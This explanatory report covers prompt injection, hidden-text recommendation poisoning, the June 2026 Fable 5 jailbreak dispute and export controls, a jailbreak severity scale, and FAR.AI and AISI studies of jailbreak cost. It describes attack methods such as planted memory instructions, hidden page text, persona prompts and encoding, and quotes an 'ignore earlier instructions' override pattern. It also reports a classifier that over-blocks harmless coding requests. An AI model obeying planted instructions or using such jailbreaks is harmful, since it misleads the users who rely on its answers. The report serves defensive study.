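Patching one flaw doesn't necessarily protect against the next. CoSnitch was the third flaw Varonis had found in Microsoft's Copilot products that year, and all three let an attacker take data after a single click. Ars Technica concluded that language models can't solve the root causes of prompt injection. Better models and filters can still make attacks fail much more often, as Anthropic's browsing tests of Claude Opus 4.8 showed, but a company can't safely assume they will stop every attempt.

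After a theft, the priority is to cancel the stolen credentials. GitHub quickly deleted the pages where the Nx malware had posted its victims' secrets, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours later. Attackers used such tokens in a second wave to expose private repositories. GitHub then cancelled tokens in bulk, which left only about 5% valid by the evening of 30 August. This didn't cover every kind of credential, and more than 40% of the leaked tokens for publishing software packages still worked when Wiz wrote its analysis.

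Cline cancelled its stolen token within about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline also changed its publishing system to support OpenID Connect, which lets an automated process prove its identity for each release instead of using a permanent token. This can leave an attacker with less to steal, but it doesn't make a bot less likely to follow planted instructions.

Anthropic says it disrupted GTG-50020's activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, but it doesn't describe the changes. Closing the group's own accounts would not have been enough, because it also used its victims' keys, including keys to other providers' models. Anthropic advises companies to protect AI keys as carefully as any other production credentials.

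Adversa recommends limiting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. One part of the system would read the text without access to tools or secrets, and pass only structured data to the part that can act. The agent would also need a person's approval before contacting a new address or publishing anything. Adversa sells a product that enforces such limits, so it stands to gain from this advice. But the Nx attack offers some independent support for it. Gemini was restricted to one folder by default, and this stopped about the same share of its interactions as refusals did for Claude.

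Requiring approval for such actions works only if someone is there to give it. Cline's bot and the evaluation system that GTG-50020 attacked were both automated. For agents that run unattended, Adversa recommends blocking the actions altogether.

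## Hidden text that steers what AI systems recommend or report

Besides stealing secrets, attackers can use planted text to change what a model tells somebody else. They may want an assistant to recommend a product, hiring software to favour a candidate, or an email filter to let a phishing message through. The person relying on the answer may never notice that it was altered.

A hidden instruction works only if an AI system reads and obeys it. Most surveys count planted instructions without testing whether any system read or obeyed them.

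### Microsoft's study of recommendation poisoning

On 10 February, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft found that some of these requests also included instructions to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An assistant with a memory feature may save these instructions as the user's own preference and apply them in later conversations.

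Microsoft researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples are instructions to treat a website as an authority, but the most aggressive prompts put a whole sales pitch into the assistant's memory.

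These numbers don't show how common the practice is. Microsoft didn't say how many links it had examined, and it would have missed buttons on pages that nobody emailed. It called the technique widespread, partly because similar wording turned up in unrelated industries, but the companies may have used the same tools. Microsoft traced the practice to free software such as CiteMET, which supplies ready-made code for the buttons. Promoters call these tools an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means making a website rank higher in search results).

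Microsoft used a fictional website to show that an assistant could save a site as a trusted source, but it did not measure whether the prompts changed any assistant's recommendations. It also did not report how many people clicked the real links, and its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

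The method falls between direct and indirect prompt injection, because the company writes the instruction but it reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. Training a model to distrust web pages may therefore not help much, since the model is supposed to do what its user asks. Users can protect themselves somewhat, as most assistants let them view and delete saved memories.

### What a planted memory does to later answers

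*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how a planted instruction affects a model's later answers. Five models each summarised a news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants, then wrote notes about the user. The line was meant to make the models record that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. With their notes in memory, the models then answered questions about 100 everyday decisions.

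Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the false preference every time. Afterwards, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out something critical, compared with 21% and 7% when the article didn't contain the line. When one user with an attached garage asked where to run a generator out of the rain, Gemini suggested an eave or awning and didn't mention carbon monoxide. The line had a smaller effect on GLM-5.3 Flash, whose rate rose from 11% to 34%. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the preference, and GPT-6 Luna rarely saved any part of it. The line made no measurable difference to how often either model left out something critical.

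Twenty of the questions, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, had no single right answer. With the planted preference in memory, DeepSeek chose for the user without explaining the trade-off in 95% of its answers, and Gemini did so in 80%. With neutral memory, the models almost never did this.

The experiment shows that one planted line can affect answers on unrelated subjects. Cahyono didn't test promotional text, so we can't conclude that telling an assistant to trust a company makes it favour that company. The memory system was also a simple one built for the experiment, and commercial assistants may filter what they save.

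### Surveys of instructions in web pages

In April 2026 Google published a survey of prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched the archive for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then classified the matches by intent, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were false alarms, often from articles explaining prompt injection.

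Google sorted what remained into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, promotion, deterrence of AI agents, data theft and destruction, but didn't say what share each category made up. It reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, we can't tell whether that means a few more pages or thousands.

Unit 42 had published its own survey in March, using the company's telemetry. It reports percentages, but not the number of pages or how they were sampled. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), has the best estimate of prevalence. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. This is a minimum, since they looked for known English phrases and would have missed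 disguised ones. Adding examples from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

| Apparent goal | Unit 42 | Khodayari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or irrelevant output | 28.6% | 55.0% |
| Promotion | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Restricting AI systems' access to a page or use of it | 8.1% | 26.6% |
| Detecting AI bots | Not listed | 20.1% |
| Deleting data or running commands | 14.2% | 1.0% |
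| Getting an AI moderator to approve banned content | 9.5% | Not listed |
| Making payments | 6.2% | Not listed |
| Revealing secrets | No share given | 0.1% |
| Other or unclear | 24.8% | 17.1% |

The shares in Khodayari and colleagues' column add up to more than 100% because one instruction could have several goals. Unit 42's promotion figure covers attempts to push a site up in AI recommendations, but not demands for positive reviews, which it counts separately. Unit 42 also gives two figures for content moderation, 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in the description of a chart. The larger is probably right, because it brings the total to 99.5%.

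Neither column reliably shows what share of the instructions are malicious. Unit 42 rates the goals of at least 38% of its examples as high or critical severity, but it bases the rating on what would happen if an AI system obeyed. For example, it gives a critical rating to a hidden comment with instructions for AI systems to delete their database, although the comment could do nothing unless an agent had access to a database. Google found similar commands and thought most came from individual website authors who were experimenting or joking. Instructions to produce random numbers are just as ambiguous, since the author may be playing a prank or trying to ruin the data a crawler collects.

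The promotional instructions are easier to interpret. Unit 42 found a site impersonating a betting company, with a footer that presented it as the only one to trust. A spa's page contained instructions to praise the spa and not criticize it, and a personal website contained instructions for hiring software to rate its owner as extremely qualified. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions promoting job candidates on 23 sites.

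Counts of instructions can exaggerate how many people are involved. Khodayari and colleagues found 542 instructions for AI systems to cite a particular source, but they came from only two sites, while 2,141 instructions meant to protect personal information were spread across 1,501 sites. Many instructions are also old. About 66% of the pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier already contained one.

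### Whether AI systems read and obey the text

About half of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. An assistant given only the page's text would not receive them.

An assistant that searches the web must select a page before reading it. *SearchInject* (2026) criticises common tests of prompt injection for leaving out this step. Its defence detects suspicious pages in the search results and withholds them from the model. This cut the model's exposure to planted instructions by about 83%, with little effect on the ranking of ordinary results. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on promoting web pages, where tests often assume that a rewritten page will still reach the model.

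Some attackers also push their pages up the search results so that AI agents are more likely to find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two such campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

To measure how often models follow the planted instructions, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They presented each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 0.6% for closed models and 4.2% for small open-weight ones.

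Small models followed the hidden instruction in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that the instruction was hidden. Rates were lower with the full web code, partly because the pages were too long for some models to produce a usable summary. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

These results suggest that most instructions now on the web would fail against a leading model. But the average includes everything from pranks to promotion, and a well-written instruction could succeed far more often. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments that biased the answers of two public products, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. It also cites evidence that AI search engines filter out many old tricks for raising a page's rank, while text aimed at the model that writes the answer still works.

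### Attacks on email filters and advertisement reviewers

An email filter reads every incoming message, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for it to find the planted text. CrowdStrike describes one case in which attackers hid instructions in a phishing email to confuse an AI system that sorts messages by risk. Such an attack might work even if the filter doesn't follow the instructions, because any text that makes it misjudge the message could help the attacker.

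CrowdStrike doesn't name the attackers or the filter, or say whether the email got through. The case therefore shows that someone planted the text, but not that the method worked.

In December 2025, Unit 42 found a web page containing hidden instructions for AI advertisement reviewers to approve it. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Unit 42 counted 24 prompt injection attempts on the page, some of them in Base64 or in several languages. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed advertisement reviewer.

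That much effort was unusual. Unit 42 classified 85.2% of the methods it saw as social engineering, such as posing as an administrator or presenting the request as a compliance check. Talos had also found that attackers using coding agents mostly relied on plain claims rather than sophisticated encoding.

### Manipulation or marketing

Businesses have reason to care what AI assistants recommend. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Google's AI overviews, ChatGPT and Gemini named at least one product or brand in 700 of 836 answers to requests for product recommendations. Marketers call the effort to appear in such answers generative engine optimisation, which *GEO-Bench* (2026) defines as editing one's own content so that an AI-powered engine shows it more prominently.

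One view is that this is just search marketing. Companies have tailored pages to search engines for decades, and the makers of the "Summarize with AI" tools present them as another way to get cited. A company that calls itself a trusted source is also making an ordinary advertising claim, which an assistant should be able to discount.

Microsoft compares the buttons to adware because the planted memory stays with the user, promotes the company repeatedly and arrives without clear consent. This comparison is the stronger argument in the cases Microsoft found, because the visitor asked for a summary and the company added a second request in the visitor's name. Even part of the search trade treats planted instructions as a security problem. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* says content written for AI systems is now "an attack surface".

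Product descriptions are harder to judge. *SCI-Defense* (2026) examines listings that contain no commands but promote the product with sales techniques such as appeals to authority and false urgency. Such listings can push an item to the top of an AI ranking. Safety classifiers don't flag them, and rewriting every listing on a shopping site in neutral language also changes the honest ones. *GEO-Bench* reports that an AI judge could tell effective manipulation from ordinary text, but that filtering it out was still difficult.

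Not every instruction to an AI system is manipulative. Google considers it benign for a website to ask that AI summaries include useful context. Publishers who tell crawlers not to reuse their work are defending their own interests, and Khodayari and colleagues decline to fault either side. Unit 42's own article opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the malicious examples below it.

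Hidden text is a useful clue, but not a sufficient test. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of instructions were invisible to human visitors, whereas visible text was the most common method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. The fake betting site openly displayed its message to AI systems, and it would have been fraudulent even without that message.

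## The June 2026 bypass of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, all users of Claude Fable 5 lost access to it for more than two weeks after the US government acted on fears of what a bypass of the model could unlock. The bypass had no confirmed victims, and Anthropic and many security specialists replied that it had unlocked nothing new.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use Mythos. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had jailbroken Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The White House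 asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the NSA answered that Fable's guardrails could be removed.

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls on both models. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt access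 to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier.

### What the bypass obtained

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

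Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the research at Anthropic's request and gives more detail in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused one request about this code but complied with another, and the researchers then carried out several steps by hand. Moussouris describes the results as scripts for testing repairs, whereas Anthropic says one piece of code demonstrated an exploit. Both may be accurate, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

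The comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's researchers hadn't demonstrated a new danger, but their method might still work on harder targets. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment to settle this. Testers would take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, some would try to exploit it using Fable and the bypass, and others using the weaker models. If those using Fable did better, the bypass would give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere.

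### The government's reasons

The government has made little of its technical reasoning public, so its case rests mainly on officials' statements and anonymous briefings. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks also said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

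A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down but no details of the threat. By that evening, Anthropic knew which bypass the government probably meant, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, describes a demonstration of it. The two sides disagree about how much Anthropic knew earlier in the day, when officials were pressing it to act. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon had reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first, which would support the government's account.

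Officials also argued that Fable was a special case, and one told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because none surpassed the level of Mythos. On this view, a gap in Fable's guardrails matters more than the same gap in a weaker model's, because Fable's block access to more dangerous abilities. This is a fair reason for caution, and it may explain why the NSA and Anthropic reached such different conclusions. The NSA considered whether someone could remove the guardrails, while Anthropic looked at what the researchers had obtained. But to justify withdrawing the model, the government needed some evidence that the method could reach Mythos's more dangerous abilities, and it has published none.

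Another reported reason was concern about Chinese access. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a concern that an outside group had got into Mythos, but Semafor couldn't establish which group or how. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. If a group did reach Mythos directly, it would not have needed to jailbreak Fable, and a better classifier on Fable would not have stopped it.

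In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the decision, and said the law didn't require such a review.

### What outside experts thought

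Moussouris argued that the behaviour wasn't a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. Her judgement is more credible because she had read the research, but Anthropic chose her to read it, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had.

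Dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to Moussouris, colleagues who signed had not yet read Amazon's research. The letter is therefore better evidence of the profession's view of the policy than of what the bypass could do. Schneier (2026) was less sympathetic to Anthropic, pointing out in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that Fable was supposed to be the safe version and that people had got past its restrictions within days.

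Some critics objected to the process more than to the technical judgement. Senator Mark Warner accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict exports of AI models, but wanted clear rules. He also questioned whether hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision, since the administration was already in a dispute with the company over military uses of Claude. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the decision.

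### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's defence depends on distinguishing three grades of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak reaches only the probably innocent requests in the classifiers' "safety margin", or sometimes ambiguous material just beyond it. For example, it might get the model to point out a well-known bug that it would normally decline to discuss. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help, such as writing one type of malicious program. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous help, such as help with every stage of an intrusion.

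Anthropic graded Amazon's bypass as minor, along with every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, despite thousands of hours of testing before the release, but someone probably would eventually. Under this grading, Amazon's researchers did find a jailbreak, because they obtained something that Fable's safeguards had been set to block. Moussouris's objection is, in effect, that the safeguards should never have blocked it.

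Removing every jailbreak is not a realistic condition for keeping a model on sale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If one jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, every model would eventually have to be withdrawn. The proof doesn't establish how hard the next jailbreak will be to find, or how much it will let an attacker do.

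### Pliny the Liberator and other claims

Shortly after the release, and before Amazon announced its jailbreak, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and published what was supposedly the system prompt.

Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Fable passes sensitive requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a user could mistake that model's answers for Fable's, though SecurityWeek doesn't say whether Pliny did. Anthropic said that Pliny had gotten past the model's own refusals but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. It reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone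 had used Fable to produce dangerous material, but outsiders can't check that review.

Part of the dispute was over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must provide meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Later in June, it defined jailbreaks more broadly as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and included a minor grade for those unlikely to cause harm. Pliny's results could count as a jailbreak under the second definition but not the first.

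0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tested Fable 5 with methods it already knew. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. The fall from 130 is an improvement, but it was measured on old methods, which developers have had the most time to train against. The counts also don't show how much each method got the model to do.

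A July claim that one universal jailbreak works on all major models would, if true, be far more serious than the June bypass. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both withstood tests by the research organisation FAR.AI that month (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). The results do not support the claim, although the testers may not have tried the same method.

### The new classifier and the cost of over-blocking

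Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* puts the figure at 99.9%, higher than Anthropic claimed.) Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

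The figure covers only one known technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable can still identify the same vulnerabilities, because the classifier detects the request but doesn't change the model's abilities. Fable also sends each blocked request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify those vulnerabilities too. For the flaws in Amazon's research, the fix may therefore have changed which model answers more than it limited what a user can learn.

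Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags routine coding and debugging requests more often, but gave no rate. Harmless requests far outnumber attacks, so even a low rate can affect many people. If 100 of a million coding requests were harmful, a classifier that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would block about 10,000 harmless requests, and only about one in 100 blocked requests would be harmful.

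These users still get an answer, but from a weaker model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this is a serious loss because debugging is defenders' daily work and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other American developers to make their guardrails oversensitive to avoid export controls. The Resilient Cyber article gives a small example of the problem, in which its author asked Fable for recent research on jailbreaks and the classifier switched the conversation to Opus 4.8.

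Looser guardrails also help attackers, who often make the same requests as honest testers and falsely claim to have permission. A fair test of a safeguard therefore has to count both the harmful requests that get answered and the harmless ones that get refused. An index launched in December 2026 measures models on both (Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026)).

### A scale for severity

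In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale uses four axes to place each finding at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
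|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Public tools or weaker models do as well | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
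| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level, so a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another, as in Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is.

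Anthropic lets reviewers raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software. The company's examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, drawn from common tutorials, rated CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

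Another example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The scorer would then have gone on to the other three axes, and the reviewers might have raised the result because so many systems were at risk. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak is CJS-0 even though the model's output is the same.

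Amazon's bypass would probably also get CJS-0 or close to it, because weaker models produced the same results. A positive result in Mowshowitz's experiment would change that score, since it would show a capability gain that Amazon's examples could not.

### Who scores, and what the scale leaves out

The people who set the capability score largely decide the outcome. They must choose which other models and tools to compare, then test them fairly. In June Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product while trying to get it back on sale. The rule against lowering a level doesn't help if the developer's first score is zero. Resilient Cyber makes a similar objection, comparing the arrangement to software companies that maintain their own systems for scoring vulnerabilities.

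Its author would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to take charge, and discloses being a founding member of OWASP's own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers more than jailbreaks. That project's founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the work there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it. 0DIN already has a separate severity score for jailbreaks, from 0 to 10 (0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*).

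The moving baseline also means that if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak guardrails, a jailbreak of Fable becomes less severe on the scale, even though attackers are better off than before. The scale correctly measures what one jailbreak adds, but it lets each developer excuse gaps in its own safeguards by pointing to gaps in other developers' safeguards.

The four axes don't include where the model is running or whether anyone is using the jailbreak. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot could be a disaster in an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber uses CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws that inspired Anthropic's proposal, to show why actual use matters. CVSS gives high scores to many flaws that attackers never exploit, and the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines on those scores.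 Anthropic does say it would respond immediately to a jailbreak that someone was using to devastate power grids or banks.

The scale also measures only hacking. Fable's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover scams that involve no hacking, and Storm-2139's sexual images and the influence operations that Anthropic disrupted wouldn't count as cyber capabilities. A jailbreak rated CJS-0 can therefore still cause other kinds of harm.

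### Whether anyone has adopted it

By November the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The criteria closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft. The system was still a proposal, and it came from the companies whose models' jailbreaks it would grade.

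The government's threshold for intervening remains unclear. A presidential order of 2 June asks developers to let officials examine powerful models up to 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating such models but decided not to publish it. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules, and that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate. He did not say how severe a jailbreak would have to be before the agency used those tools again.

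## How long and how much it takes testers to break deployed models

Controlled tests record failed attempts, which field reports usually leave out. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI tried the same pool of 1,500 attacks on four leading closed models and calculated the cost of each successful one. It found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, so its results apply to the version that returned from suspension with a new classifier.

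### How FAR.AI ran its test

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online communities. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document. The other 44 strengthen or disguise the request, for example through persona prompts, false appeals to authority, encoding or prepared follow-up messages. The testers mostly adapted the ideas instead of copying prompts, because providers block prompts that circulate widely.

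The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking, with 72 requests in each domain.

Automated judges counted an answer as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful detail. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to succeed on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. The testers saved money by first trying each combination on eight requests per domain and dropping it from any domain where it failed on more than half. A combination with a true success rate of 75% would pass this first stage about 97% of the time, so the testers probably missed few universal jailbreaks.

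| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. But both sets worked best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

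Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also withstood every combination. The expert's set contained ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

### What the prices mean

The $58 for Grok is the total cost of the random search, about $3,700, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure it is reliable, so Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who screens combinations one at a time and checks the promising ones on about 100 requests. This attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini.

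Those ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore overstates the result when it says that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". It also gives a price of $24 for hacking alone, but that is another average, and the modelled cost is $206.

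FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. The estimate uses the standard rule that if none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all possible combinations would. The same $14,000 minimum applies to biology on Grok and Gemini, so it mostly reflects how far FAR.AI searched and can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

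FAR.AI's figure of a more than hundredfold cost gap between the models compares Grok's average cost with a modelled minimum. With modelled costs for both, the gap is at least 70-fold for hacking and 140-fold for chemical weapons. These costs include only the fees for using the model. A real attacker would also need tools like FAR.AI's and might lose accounts.

The automated judges undercounted successful jailbreaks. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the judges had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, and a third of those in biology. If the judges missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be that even, because ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 met the threshold, but the zeros for biology are still weaker evidence than they look.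 The problem seems smaller for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, since the reviewers confirmed no jailbreaks in 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

A more important limit is that FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. It left out programs that revise a prompt after each refusal because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. In the JailbreakRadar comparison, such programs got past a filter that stopped every fixed prompt. FAR.AI also tested models through a plain chat connection, not as agents with tools.

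The result is compatible with 0DIN's report of 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, because a method can succeed on some requests, or on less dangerous ones, without coming close to FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak when they can adapt their attacks to the model. Davies (2025) reported in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the specialists had broken every model they had tried.

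| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) |
| One model, by subject | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models of different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Companies have put most of their effort into blocking a narrow set of dangerous requests, so a model that resists biological misuse for hours may produce abusive text after ten minutes of attempts. This difference helps explain why a company can report strong safeguards on the same day that users post screenshots of a jailbreak, and why both may be right.

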